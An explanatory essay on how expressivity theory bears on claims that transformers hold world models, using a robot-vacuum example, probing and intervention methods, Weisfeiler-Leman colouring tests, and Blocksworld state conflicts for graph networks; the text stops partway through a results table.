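# What expressivity theory rules in and out for claims about transformer world models

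## What a world-model claim says and how a limit could test it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such networks, and some of their best-known results concern world models, which are internal states from which a simple readout recovers the state of the system that generated the input. In expressivity theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, researchers prove which functions a network of a given design can compute for some setting of its weights, and which it cannot compute for any. Minsky and Papert studied such limits for earlier networks in 1969, and their results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research. Whether such a proof can confirm or refute a claim about a world model depends on how one states the claim.

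### How a transformer works

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner moves around a room divided into a four-by-four grid of squares. It logs its moves with three symbols: L for a quarter turn left, R for a quarter turn right, and F for one square forward. The log records only completed moves, so F never appears when a wall is directly in front of the vacuum. An engineer trains a transformer on many such logs. Given the log so far, the transformer outputs a probability for each possible next symbol. Language models do the same with text. The units of input, here L, R and F, are called tokens.

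The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers at any point in the stack are the network's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of interpretability, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

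Here hₗ is the set of vectors after layer l, one for each token. Attn is attention, the step that moves information between positions. For each position, it scores the positions it may draw on (in a next-token predictor, that position and the earlier ones), turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted sum of information from those positions. MLP is a small network that transforms each position's vector separately. Both steps add to the vector instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use what earlier layers added. After the last layer, the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the vector at the final token.

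A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a log of ten moves and a log of ten thousand pass through the same layers. Much of the theory of what transformers cannot do starts from this fact.

### Why researchers disagree

Knowing where the vacuum stands and which way it faces helps predict its next move, because these facts determine whether an F can come next. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) makes the same argument about text. A story describes a changing situation, and a good way to continue it, perhaps the only fully reliable way, is to infer the situation, work out how it changes next, and describe the result. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, goes further and claims that a large network trained to predict text does learn a compressed, usable representation of the world that produced the text.

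The opposing view is that a network can predict well without a world model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Rulers appeared more often beside the malignant lesions in its training photographs, and the network learned to treat a ruler as a sign of malignancy. Predicting the vacuum's moves allows shortcuts too. In a room four squares wide, a fourth F is impossible after FFF, wherever the vacuum began. A network that stored enough such rules might predict almost perfectly without representing which square the vacuum is in.

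Mitchell reports that language researchers split almost evenly in a 2022 survey on whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computation, understand language in a non-trivial sense. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that Yann LeCun, who left Meta to build world models at a start-up called AMI, regards large language models as a dead end. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* that the capacity to model a changing world does not simply emerge from learning to predict patterns, and that brains have it from the start. Better test scores would not settle the disagreement, because both camps can explain a high score and they dispute how the network achieves it.

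### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict a property of the world from a network's activations, while the network stays frozen. For the vacuum, one would run the transformer on a few thousand logs, save the activations at the last token after some layer, and fit a linear map from those activations to the vacuum's true square and heading. One would then judge the probe by its score on logs left out of its training.

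That score has to be compared with a baseline. Andreas describes an experiment on texts about pouring coloured liquids between beakers, in which a linear probe recovered the complete state of about 75 per cent of the beakers, but guessing that no beaker ever changes gets 63 per cent. The probe also has to be weak. If the transformer's activations were only a compressed copy of the log, a powerful nonlinear probe could unpack the log, replay the moves and arrive at the right square on its own, and as Mitchell points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the success would be due to the probe. Most researchers therefore prefer linear probes.

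Even a perfect score from a weak probe shows only that the information is present. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents the word.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes the activations partway through a run, often by adding a multiple of a fixed vector, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the claim is true. For example, if the vacuum is two squares from the wall and the edit changes its represented position to right against the wall, the probability of F should fall to nearly zero.

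The two tests can give different results in practice. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into many separate features and edited the ones a probe relied on most. Many of these had little influence on the model's behaviour, though a smaller group affected both the probe and the behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that even a successful edit may alter several features at once, or work through a pathway that does not correspond to the mechanism under study, so they treat it only as evidence of causal influence.

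### The definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

*What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns these practices into a definition. It illustrates the definition with a robot vacuum that observes its room through a camera. The parts of the definition are as follows, with the log in place of the camera.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the vacuum |
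|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the room and the vacuum's path through it |
| α: W → X | observation | the logging of moves |
| X | input | the log |
| f₁: X → Z | the network up to a chosen cut | the lower layers |
| Z | internal state at the cut | the activations after those layers |
| f₂: Z → Y | the rest of the network | the upper layers |
| Y | output | probabilities for L, R and F |
| M | candidate world model | square and heading on a floor plan |
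| g: Z → M | simple readout | a linear probe |
| φ₁: W → M | modelling function | marking the vacuum's place on the floor plan |

The whole network is f = f₂ ∘ f₁, which means f₁ followed by f₂. The internal state Z contains the world model M if

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

As a diagram:

```
X ──f₁──> Z ──f₂──> Y
↑         │
α         g
│         ↓
W ──φ₁──> M
```

There are two ways to mark the vacuum's position on the floor plan. A person can look at the room and mark where the vacuum stands. Alternatively, a log records data from the room, the network's lower layers process the log, and a probe converts their output into a mark. The equation requires the two marks to match. Because real networks make mistakes, the definition requires only a good approximation, and an approximate match counts as evidence of a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour.

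Without restrictions on g and φ₁, any model would satisfy the definition, because anyone could pick an arbitrary g, call its output M, and define φ₁ as the composite of the other three functions. Both g and φ₁ must therefore come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. The usual class for g is the linear functions. The domain of φ₁ may be a real living room, so the best available standard for φ₁ is often that a person can describe the function in understandable terms, which Li and colleagues admit is vague.

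In a transformer, the natural cut is across all token positions after a given layer, because everything the upper layers receive passes through it. A probe that uses only the last token still fits, because g can discard the other positions.

Andreas proposed a scale of models that runs from a lookup table, through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the moving planets), to a full simulator. Li and colleagues' definition requires only something like the map. A model must represent the current state, but it need not be able to work out what would follow from a different move. Other researchers define world models by behaviour. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), for example, tests whether a model learns new tasks as if it had a world model.

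A lookup table shows why the choice between the two approaches matters. A table for the vacuum could list every possible log of twenty moves, at most 3²⁰ or about 3.5 billion, with the right probabilities beside each, and it would predict perfectly. Li and colleagues make the same point with a table for tic-tac-toe and think it unhelpful to say that such a system has a model of the game. The vacuum's table has only one internal state between input and output, the number of the matching row. The rows can be in any order, so in general no linear function of the row number gives the vacuum's square.

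There is a loophole if Z has a separate coordinate for each row, because a linear readout can then attach the correct square to every row. But that readout is a second table as large as the first, and it fails on any row missing from its training data. Either limiting the size of g or testing on held-out logs closes the loophole.

### Learned, emergent and causal

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude cases where the equation holds for uninteresting reasons.

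A world model is learned if no function as simple as g recovers it directly from the input. If the vacuum's log instead recorded compass moves (N, E, S and W), the vacuum's column would be its starting column plus the number of E's minus the number of W's, which is a linear function of the log. We would then learn nothing about a network trained on such logs by finding the column inside it with a linear probe, because a linear probe could also recover the column from the raw log.

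The log of turns is different because the effect of an F depends on all the turns before it. LF and RF leave the vacuum on opposite sides of its starting square, while LL and RL leave it where it was. Adding up a fixed displacement for each token in each place in the log cannot produce all four results. A linear probe that succeeds on this network therefore relies on something the lower layers computed.

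This condition affects published claims. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the language model Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from their names. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. Averaging the word vectors in a name and applying a linear probe is a linear function of the words, so the comparison comes close to the formal condition. The static vectors explained 50 to 59 per cent of the variance in coordinates and 42 to 57 per cent of the variance in year of death, compared with 87 and 78 per cent for Llama-2-7B. A large part of what the probes found was therefore available before the network did any computation, but a substantial part was not. Barenholtz concludes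 that decoding alone cannot establish that language models have world models, not that they lack them.

A similar problem arises with physical systems. Floris Takens proved that 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct an n-dimensional system. A network that seems to have recovered a hidden system from such readings may therefore have done little more than pass its input along.

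A world model is emergent if no equally simple function recovers it from the output. If the engineer had trained the network to print the vacuum's square, finding the square in the upper layers would be unsurprising. But the network that predicts moves outputs only enough to show whether a wall is ahead. Many combinations of square and heading share that property, so the output doesn't determine the square.

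Neither condition requires the network to use M. For example, the state Z might have two parts, one containing a floor plan and the other containing everything the upper layers read. A world model is causally complete if some function φ₂ satisfies φ₂ ∘ g = f₂, so that the floor plan alone determines the output. This condition is demanding outside toy problems. A weaker condition concerns only one aspect of the output, A, which a function q extracts from Y, and requires q ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g. For the vacuum, A could be whether F is possible.

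The standard example is a network trained on Amazon reviews, in which Radford and colleagues found a single neuron that tracked the sentiment of the text. Fixing it at zero produced negative continuations, and fixing it at one produced positive ones. The neuron controlled the review's sentiment without determining the next character. Li and colleagues also allow for local world models, which work on only part of the world, and suspect that these are the best available in general-purpose systems.

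### What a design can compute and what training finds

Expressivity is whether some setting of the weights lets a network of a given design compute a function, and learnability is whether training on finite data finds such a setting. A network can therefore fail at a task that its design can express. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) gives a clear example with parity, the task of deciding whether the number of marked tokens in a sequence is even or odd. Several theories predict that transformers will fail at parity because they cannot express it. The small transformers in the study did fail, but they could not fit even their training examples. This points to an obstacle in training, so the theories' explanation for the failure is probably wrong.

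Expressivity results come as upper and lower bounds. An upper bound shows that every function a given architecture can compute belongs to some class, so the architecture can't compute anything outside that class. For transformers, these classes are usually defined by circuits of limited depth. A lower bound shows that the architecture can compute certain functions, and the proof usually constructs weights that compute them. The gap between the two bounds can be wide, and the bounds don't settle whether a transformer can perform a task that falls in it.

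### Four inferences from a bound to a world model

An upper bound can refute a world-model claim because g is simple. A transformer cut off after some layer, with a linear probe attached, is a small transformer with a linear output. If no network of that design can compute the vacuum's heading from its log, no layer contains the heading in a form that a linear probe could read.

For example, tracking the vacuum's heading can require computing parity. In a log that contains only turns, replacing one R with an L reverses the final heading, so for a given length the heading depends on whether the number of R's is even or odd. Transformers with hard attention, where each head attends to exactly one position instead of taking a weighted average, cannot compute parity at every length, so they cannot represent the exact heading at every length.

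The refutation holds only under its premises. Ordinary transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average, and the known upper bound on what they can compute does not exclude parity. Requiring the network to store its numbers in a fixed number of bits, however long the input grows, excludes parity again. This is one of several cases in which, as Altabaa and colleagues stress, changing a technical assumption reverses the result. The refutation also fails if the probe g is more powerful, because g may then compute what the network cannot. And a proof that exact computation is impossible does not rule out a network that gets the heading right on nearly all the logs it is likely to receive, which the definition would count as an approximate world model.

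A construction can show that a claim is possible. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs compile into soft-attention transformers. Its basic operation counts how many tokens so far satisfy some condition. For the vacuum with the compass log, a program only needs to count the E's and W's and compare the difference with the width of the room. So a transformer with the right weights can predict the east and west walls correctly at any length. A successful linear probe would also mean least on this log, because the column was already linear in the input. C-RASP gives no construction for the log of turns because it cannot express parity, but the task may still be possible for transformers, which can do things that C-RASP cannot.

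Neither kind of bound shows what a trained network does. Training may not find the weights constructed in a proof, as seems to happen with parity, or it may produce a different solution, such as the collection of shortcuts about walls. A theorem about the architecture applies equally to a network that contains a floor plan and to one that has only the shortcuts. Telling these networks apart requires a probe, an intervention and a test on unfamiliar inputs.

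Finally, a bound that covers all input lengths implies nothing about any one length. Such a theorem shows that no single network of fixed size can handle every log. For logs of exactly twenty moves, a large enough network can store the table of 3.5 billion rows. Given enough width, it can also gather the whole log at one position and leave the remaining work to the MLP. Most impossibility results therefore don't apply to claims about a game of limited length or a fixed test set, unless the proof includes a minimum network size for that length. The nearest experimental counterpart to an all-lengths theorem is a test of length generalization, which means training a network on short inputs and testing it on much longer ones.

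### Three questions for every case

If the network tracks the vacuum's position, two logs that leave the vacuum on different squares must produce different activations, because no readout can separate inputs that produce the same activations. For networks that operate on graphs, colouring tests can determine in advance which inputs will do so.

The expressivity limits that apply to a world-model claim depend on what the transformer would have to compute. Suppose the claim is that it tracks a vacuum's position from a log of its movements. If the log records compass directions, the vacuum's column is the number of moves east minus the number of moves west. If the log records turns instead, finding the vacuum's square requires tracking its heading and using that heading to update its position at each step.

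For the vacuum, a description of what the researchers measured would include the lengths of the training and test logs, the size of the probe, its score compared with that of the same probe on the raw log, and whether changing the represented position to one next to a wall lowered the probability of F.

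## Blocksworld states that message-passing networks cannot tell apart

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. Numbered blocks stand in towers on a table, an arm moves one block at a time, and a goal lists which block should rest on which. A state is a list of facts such as on(3, 2), which means that block 3 sits directly on block 2. The transformer that predicts the vacuum's moves has to infer the state of the room from a log, whereas a planning network receives the full state as input and only has to preserve that information. Message-passing networks, a widely used design, lose part of it, and theory identifies which states they cannot tell apart.

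A graph neural network receives the relations among the blocks but not their names, so swapping the names of two blocks throughout changes nothing, and what the network learns from four blocks can apply to forty. Horčík and Šír (2024), in *Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks in Planning Domains*, attribute both the good generalisation of these networks and their limited expressive power to this invariance to names.

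### Message passing and colouring

A graph consists of vertices and the edges that join them. In a message-passing network every vertex v carries a vector, and each layer updates that vector from the vectors of v's neighbours. Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, write the general form as

fₜ(v) = merge( fₜ₋₁(v), aggr {{ fₜ₋₁(w) : w is a neighbour of v }} )

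The double braces mark a multiset, an unordered collection in which repeats count. The function aggr combines the neighbours' vectors, usually by adding them, and merge combines the result with v's own vector. Every vertex uses the same two functions, and training sets the weights inside them. After the last layer, the network adds all the vertex vectors and computes its output from the total. For a planner, the output might be the number of moves still needed to reach the goal.

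The 1-WL test, named after Weisfeiler and Leman, follows the same scheme with colours in place of vectors:

1. Colour each vertex according to its label, or give all vertices one colour if they have no labels.
2. For each vertex, write down its colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours.
3. Recolour the graph so that two vertices share a new colour only if their records match.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of colours stops growing.
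5. Count the vertices of each colour.

If two graphs give different counts, they are not isomorphic, meaning no renaming of vertices turns one into the other. Graphs with equal counts may or may not be isomorphic.

One graph consists of two separate rings of six unlabelled vertices, and another consists of a single ring of twelve. All the vertices start out grey. Each has exactly two neighbours, so in the first round all twenty-four have the record "grey, with two grey neighbours" and turn the same new colour, say blue. There is still only one colour, so the test stops with twelve blue vertices in each graph.

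The histograms are equal although the graphs differ. A six-step walk returns to its starting vertex on a small ring but not on the large one. Both walks end at a blue vertex, and the colour doesn't indicate whether the walk has visited that vertex before.

Morris and colleagues prove that if 1-WL gives two vertices the same colour after t rounds, a message-passing network gives them the same vector after t layers, whatever its weights. The proof is by induction on the number of layers. Vertices with the same label start with the same vector. The induction step assumes the claim holds after t − 1 layers. Two vertices that share a colour after t rounds also shared one after t − 1 rounds, when their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. By the assumption, the two vertices have the same vector after t − 1 layers, and their neighbours have the same multiset of vectors. The functions aggr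 and merge therefore receive identical inputs at both vertices and return identical outputs.

Morris and colleagues also prove a converse, that with suitable weights a network separates everything that 1-WL separates. Horčík and Šír state it with a size limit. For any chosen size, some network separates all the graphs up to that size that 1-WL separates, but larger graphs may need a different network.

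### Two variables or three

Cai, Fürer and Immerman proved in 1992 that 1-WL separates two graphs exactly when some sentence of the logic C2 is true of one and false of the other. C2 is first-order logic with only two variables, x and y, plus counting phrases such as "there are at least three". A sentence may reuse a variable, so C2 can describe a long path by saying that x has a neighbour y, which has a neighbour x, and so on. But each reuse discards the vertex the variable stood for before. As Horčík and Šír explain, C2 therefore cannot express whether a path of more than two steps has closed into a cycle. A third variable could keep standing for the starting vertex while the other two move along the path.

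Stronger tests colour tuples of vertices instead of single vertices, and the k-WL test colours k-tuples. In each round, for each position in a tuple, it substitutes every vertex of the graph in turn and records the colours of the resulting tuples. *A Short Tutorial on the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test and Its Variants* (Huang and Villar, 2022) distinguishes two numbering schemes in this literature. Under one, 2-WL is no stronger than 1-WL, and 3-WL is the first improvement. Under the other, the "folklore" scheme, 2-FWL has the same power as 3-WL and as C3, the logic with three variables.

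2-FWL colours ordered pairs (u, v). A pair's starting colour depends on whether u and v are the same vertex, neighbours or neither. In each round, the test records the colours of (w, v) and (u, w) together for every vertex w. On the rings, one round gives pairs two steps apart their own colour, because exactly one w is next to both vertices. The next round separates the graphs. For two vertices three steps apart on a ring of six, two choices of w are next to u and two steps from v, one in each direction, but on the ring of twelve there is only one. The test has to colour 144 pairs instead of 12 vertices, and the number of tuples grows quickly with k.

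### Conflicts in eighteen planning domains

Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies*, used these tests to search for planning states that message-passing networks cannot tell apart. They turned each state into an object graph, in which the objects are vertices that all share one colour. The fact on(3, 2) adds two more vertices, coloured "on, first" and "on, second". Edges connect block 3, the "first" vertex, the "second" vertex and block 2 in a path, in that order. Goals are encoded as facts of a separate relation with its own colours. Two states have isomorphic object graphs exactly when they are the same up to the names of their objects, so the translation discards only those names.

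Drexler and colleagues then generated all the reachable states of small problems in 18 domains. They merged states that differ only in names, which in a domain called Gripper reduces about 1,000 states to 90, and compared the colour histograms of the rest. They count two kinds of conflict:

- An **E-conflict** is a pair of non-isomorphic states with equal histograms.
- A **V-conflict** is a pair of states with equal histograms but different distances to the goal, where the distance is the length of the shortest plan.

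Every V-conflict is also an E-conflict, because isomorphic states are equally far from the goal. A finite set of states has no E-conflicts exactly when some message-passing network can identify every distinct state in it, and no V-conflicts exactly when some such network can compute every state's distance to the goal.

1-WL left no conflicts in 11 of the 18 domains. The table shows the other seven and the effect of goal marking, which labels each goal fact in the input as achieved or not yet achieved. The two Blocksworld rows differ in how many kinds of action the arm has.

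| Domain | Distinct states | E-conflicts | V-conflicts | E, goals marked | V, goals marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 38 million | 1,326 | 537 | 1,062 | 273 |
| Blocksworld, 3 actions | 133,000 | 50 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Blocksworld, 4 actions | 110,000 | 54 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Ferry | 4,000 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Grid | 370,000 | 42 | 38 | 24 | 20 |
| Logistics | 38,000 | 131 | 131 | 94 | 94 |
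| Satellite | 8 million | 5,304 | 4,226 | 1,708 | 762 |

Goal marking raises the number of domains without any conflicts to 12, and the number without V-conflicts to 14. 2-FWL leaves no conflicts in any domain, even without goal marking. Some networks take the maximum of the neighbours' vectors instead of the sum, which discards repetitions. Under a version of 1-WL that also discards repetitions, the number of E-conflicts in Satellite rises to 12,908.

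One of the Blocksworld conflicts involves only four blocks. The goal is to have block 3 on block 2 and block 4 on block 1. One state already satisfies the goal. In the other, block 3 is on block 1 and block 4 is on block 2, so reaching the goal takes three moves: block 3 to the table, block 4 onto block 1, and block 3 onto block 2.

In the goal state, the fact on(3, 2) and the matching goal fact both connect block 3 to block 2, which makes a ring of six vertices. Blocks 4 and 1 form a second such ring. In the swapped state, all four blocks are in one ring of twelve vertices, which runs from 3 to 1 through "on" vertices, from 1 to 4 through goal vertices, from 4 to 2 through "on" vertices, and from 2 back to 3 through goal vertices.

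After one round, the labels give the two upper blocks a different colour from the two lower ones, because the upper blocks' neighbours are "first" vertices and the lower blocks' neighbours are "second" vertices. Each graph then has six colours with two vertices each, and further rounds don't split these colours. The facts about which blocks are clear and which are on the table don't distinguish the states either, because they attach to upper and lower blocks in the same way in both. No message-passing network that runs on these graphs can therefore determine whether the goal has been reached.

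Conflicts in other domains also come from swaps. In one Satellite problem, two satellites can photograph the target, but only one can calibrate its instrument on a particular star. The test detects that one satellite points at the star, but not whether it is the right one. In Logistics, two packages sit in two trucks, one truck in each city. Delivering the packages takes two actions if each is already in its destination city and eight if they are swapped. Goal marking cannot separate these two states because neither package has been delivered in either state.

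### Why a stronger probe does not help

No probe can distinguish the two arrangements of the four blocks, because the network's internal state is the same for both. In other cases, a more powerful probe may succeed where a linear one fails.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the blocks' individual vectors to predict whether a block is where the goal requires. Block 3 has the same vector in both states, so the probe is wrong in one of them. An added input identifying which vertex belongs to which block and which fact would fix the error, but the probe would then be getting the state from the names, not the activations.

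The result is stronger than most impossibility theorems about world models. It covers every layer and every setting of the weights, so more training cannot get around it. It also applies to two particular small inputs, and even a stored table of answers could not tell them apart, because both states lead to the same row.

The theorem assumes that the vertices are anonymous. *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions* (2022) describes the match with 1-WL for networks without vertex identifiers, and Huang and Villar note that identifiers make a network more powerful. Random starting vectors can also break ties between vertices. In *Return to Tradition*, Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2024) note that the universal guarantee for this method assumes exponentially wide layers and comes with no result on generalisation. The theorem also does not carry over directly to transformers,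 where attention can link any two positions.

### Rare conflicts and good planners

The 54 E-conflicts in four-action Blocksworld involve at most 108 of about 110,000 distinct states, or about one in a thousand. The share is about the same in Satellite. A probe for the distance to the goal must be wrong on at least one state of every V-conflict, but in Blocksworld this forces at most 27 errors, so a probe could still score 99.98 per cent on the full set of distinct states. The conflicts therefore don't rule out an approximate world model, which Li and colleagues' definition allows. To see the limit in an experiment, a researcher has to test the conflicting pairs specifically.

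Conflicts can be common in some domains. Horčík and Šír sampled states from larger problems, ran networks with random weights on them, and counted the pairs of states that got equal outputs despite different distances to the goal. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, they found an average of 1,508 such pairs per problem with an encoding close to one common in planning research. A typical problem had about 116 sampled states, or some 6,700 pairs. With an encoding built on pairs of objects, the average fell below one.

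Finding no conflicts in small problems doesn't guarantee that larger ones have none. Drexler and colleagues found no conflicts in a domain called Rovers, although earlier work held that it requires C3. They think this is probably because their training set was not rich enough.

Networks trained on Blocksworld still generalise well, as Drexler and colleagues remark. One reason is that a planner can solve every problem without knowing exact distances. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) gives a general strategy of putting all the blocks on the table, then building the target towers from the bottom up. A planner that follows this strategy never has to build the swapped towers. Just before the last move, with the other blocks on the table, the graph contains a closed ring if 3 is on 2, but an open chain with two ends if 3 is wrongly on 1. The 1-WL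 test separates these two graphs within a few rounds. The four-block ambiguity therefore matters mainly when a problem starts in the swapped state, and a search program can check the list of goals without relying on the network.

More expressive power can make a planner worse. Chen and colleagues tested several learned planners on 90 Blocksworld problems. A regression on 1-WL colour counts solved 72 on average. The same regression solved 22 when it used features from 2-LWL, a variant of 2-WL that colours unordered pairs and needs less computation. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to poorer generalisation, and the 2-LWL features also take longer to compute than the 1-WL counts. Horčik, Šír and colleagues likewise found in *State Encodings for GNN-Based Lifted Planners* that the smallest of the encodings they compared worked best in practice. On twelve tasks that involved predicting molecular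 properties, however, the higher-order networks of Morris and colleagues cut the average error by 54 per cent.

### When the encoding loses the information

C2 can distinguish the four-block pair, because the sentence "some x is on some y, and x should be on y" needs only two variables and is true in the goal state and false in the swapped one. This fact is hard to recover from the object graph, where "on" and "should be on" become separate chains of vertices, and checking that both chains join the same two blocks requires detecting a closed ring. Goal marking restores the information by including it in the labels.

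Horčík and Šír give a six-block pair that C2 cannot separate. In one state, C is on B on A, and F is on E on D. In the other, the bottom blocks are swapped, so C is on B on D, and F is on E on A. The goal in both cases is C on A and F on D. Reaching it takes six moves from the first state and five from the second. To separate the states, a sentence must express that some z is on some y, y is on some x, and z should be on that same x, which requires three variables. Marking achieved goals doesn't help because no goal is achieved in either state.

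Researchers can check for such losses before they train a network or a probe, since the colouring test needs only the input graphs. The software package WLPlan (Chen, 2024) automates the check. Chen ran it on the training states of ten competition domains, using graphs that mark achieved goals. The 1-WL test separated all pairs of states with different goal distances in seven domains, including Blocksworld and Satellite. It failed to separate 22 such pairs in Floortile, 68 in Spanner and 129 in Sokoban.

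Chen's count of zero for Satellite is compatible with the 762 V-conflicts that Drexler and colleagues found there with goals marked, because Chen took states only from optimal plans, while Drexler and colleagues examined all reachable states. Chen ran only two rounds of colouring, so more rounds might remove some of the failures. 2-LWL reduced the failures in Spanner from 68 to 14 but ran out of memory in four domains.

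The gap between an encoding and the logic also affects a published explanation of when relational networks learn optimal strategies. In *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021) trained these networks, a type of graph network in which objects exchange messages through the facts that mention them. The networks learned optimal strategies in domains where C2 features are enough and failed where C3 features are necessary. The paper presents this as a confirmation of the theory. In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022), they solved some of the harder domains by adding derived facts to the input, such as chains of relations that C2 cannot express.

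Chen (2025), in *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning*, shows that relational networks cannot compute all C2 features, so the theory does not apply to them in this way. The counterexample, from *Return to Tradition*, uses two problems with two objects, a and b, one relation q, and the goal q(a, b) and q(b, a). One problem starts with q(a, a) and q(b, b) and needs two actions, while the other starts at the goal and needs none. The C2 sentence "some goal fact is not yet true" holds only in the first.

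A relational network cannot tell the two problems apart. In both, each object is the first argument of one q fact and the second argument of one q fact, and the same holds for the goal facts. Because both objects start with the same vector, all the messages match.

Chen also tested the claim on the published code. Across 100,000 random settings of the weights, the outputs for the two problems never differed by 1 per cent or more. Chen then trained the network on only these two problems for 10,000 steps. The loss never fell below 1, which is the loss from predicting the same action for both. The successes that Ståhlberg and colleagues measured remain valid, but C2 alone cannot explain them.

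Chen recommends an older encoding in which objects are the only vertices and the label on an edge records every relation that holds between two objects. This encoding lets message-passing networks distinguish the four-block pair, because only the goal state has an edge labelled both "on" and "should be on", but they still cannot distinguish the six-block pair.

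## Whether transformers merge different graphs or texts

A message-passing network merges some Blocksworld states because each vertex receives only its neighbours' vectors. Attention links every position to every other, but whether a transformer keeps those states apart depends on how it receives the graph. A transformer that receives a graph as a plain collection of vertices merges more graphs than a message-passing network does, while a language model that receives a text description merges almost nothing.

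### Attention without positions

Suppose each vertex of a graph becomes one token. Attention then updates the vector of vertex v as

h′(v) = h(v) + Σᵤ a(v, u) · W h(u)

The sum runs over all vertices u, W is a weight matrix, and the attention weight a(v, u) comes from comparing h(v) with the vectors of all the vertices. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the result depends only on h(v) and the multiset of all the vectors. The MLP doesn't change this, because it transforms each vector separately.

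This formula does not use the graph's edges. *A Survey of Graph Transformers* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes attention as message passing on a graph in which every vertex is a neighbour of every other. In both the two rings of six vertices and the ring of twelve, all vertices start with the same vector h, so every attention weight is 1/12 and the weighted sum is W h. All the vertices in both graphs therefore have identical vectors at every layer. Twelve vertices with no edges would give the same result. In Blocksworld, such a network would merge any two states that have the same number of facts of each kind.

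Designers therefore have to supply the edges in some other way. Yuan and colleagues sort these methods into four groups: making tokens from edges or larger pieces of the graph, adding an encoding of each vertex's position in the graph to its vector, adjusting the attention weights based on the graph, and combining the transformer with a message-passing network.

### Tokens for pairs and triples

With the right tokens, a standard transformer can simulate the k-WL tests. *Aligning Transformers with Weisfeiler-Leman* (Müller and Morris, 2024) begins with one token per vertex. Each token's vector includes the vertex's number of neighbours and an encoding that lets an attention head give its highest scores to exactly those neighbours. The head averages over the neighbours, and multiplying by their number gives the sum that message passing uses, so one layer reproduces one round of 1-WL.

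For larger k, every ordered k-tuple of vertices becomes a token. When k = 2, the starting vector for a pair (u, v) combines the vectors of u and v with a code for their relationship. The attention heads gather information from the same pairs that the 2-WL test compares, which are formed by replacing u or v with some vertex w. Müller and Morris prove that, with suitable weights, two tuples have the same vector after t layers exactly when k-WL gives them the same colour after t rounds. The heads can also detect whether w is a neighbour of the vertex it replaces, which makes the transformer strictly stronger than k-WL.

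The amount of computation rises steeply with k. A graph with n vertices has nᵏ tuples, and attention compares every token with every other, so it makes on the order of n²ᵏ comparisons. With triples, a graph of 100 vertices needs a million tokens and a trillion comparisons per head.

An earlier construction by Kim and colleagues in 2022 had the same running time but needed 203 attention heads for triples, the smallest tuples for which it provably exceeded 1-WL. For comparison, GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, has 96 heads in each layer. Müller and Morris reduced the 203 heads to six. They also give a design that needs less computation, with tokens only for single vertices and edges, and prove that it still separates more graphs than 1-WL.

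### Where the extra power comes from

GraphGPS is a popular framework for graph transformers in which each layer runs message passing and attention side by side and combines the results. De Schouwer, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Dong (2026), in *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers*, worked out which graphs it can separate. They used a colouring test that Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *On Structural Expressive Power of Graph Transformers*, designed for networks with attention. In each round of this test, vertex v gets a new colour determined by the multiset

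{{ (colour of u, r(v, u)) : u is any vertex }}

where r(v, u) is whatever the encoding supplies about the two vertices. If r records only whether they are neighbours, the test has the power of 1-WL. If r is the length of the shortest path between them, the test is strictly stronger. It separates the rings in one round, because a vertex on a ring of six has only one vertex at distance three and cannot reach the other ring, while a vertex on the ring of twelve has two vertices at distance three and can reach all the others.

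De Schouwer and colleagues prove that GraphGPS merges all graphs that this test merges when both use the same encodings. Without encodings, the limit is 1-WL, so adding attention to a message-passing planner would not separate the two arrangements of four blocks. GraphGPS can exceed this limit with Laplacian encodings, which give each vertex coordinates computed from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. But a sufficiently expressive message-passing network with the same encodings would separate the same graphs. De Schouwer and colleagues conclude that earlier papers credited the transformer with expressive power that came from the encodings.

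An experiment by Müller and Morris fits this conclusion. Using two encodings based on the Laplacian, they trained networks to separate 400 pairs of graphs that 1-WL or stronger tests merge. The table shows how many pairs each network separated.

| Encoding | Message passing | Transformer, vertices and edges | Transformer, connected triples |
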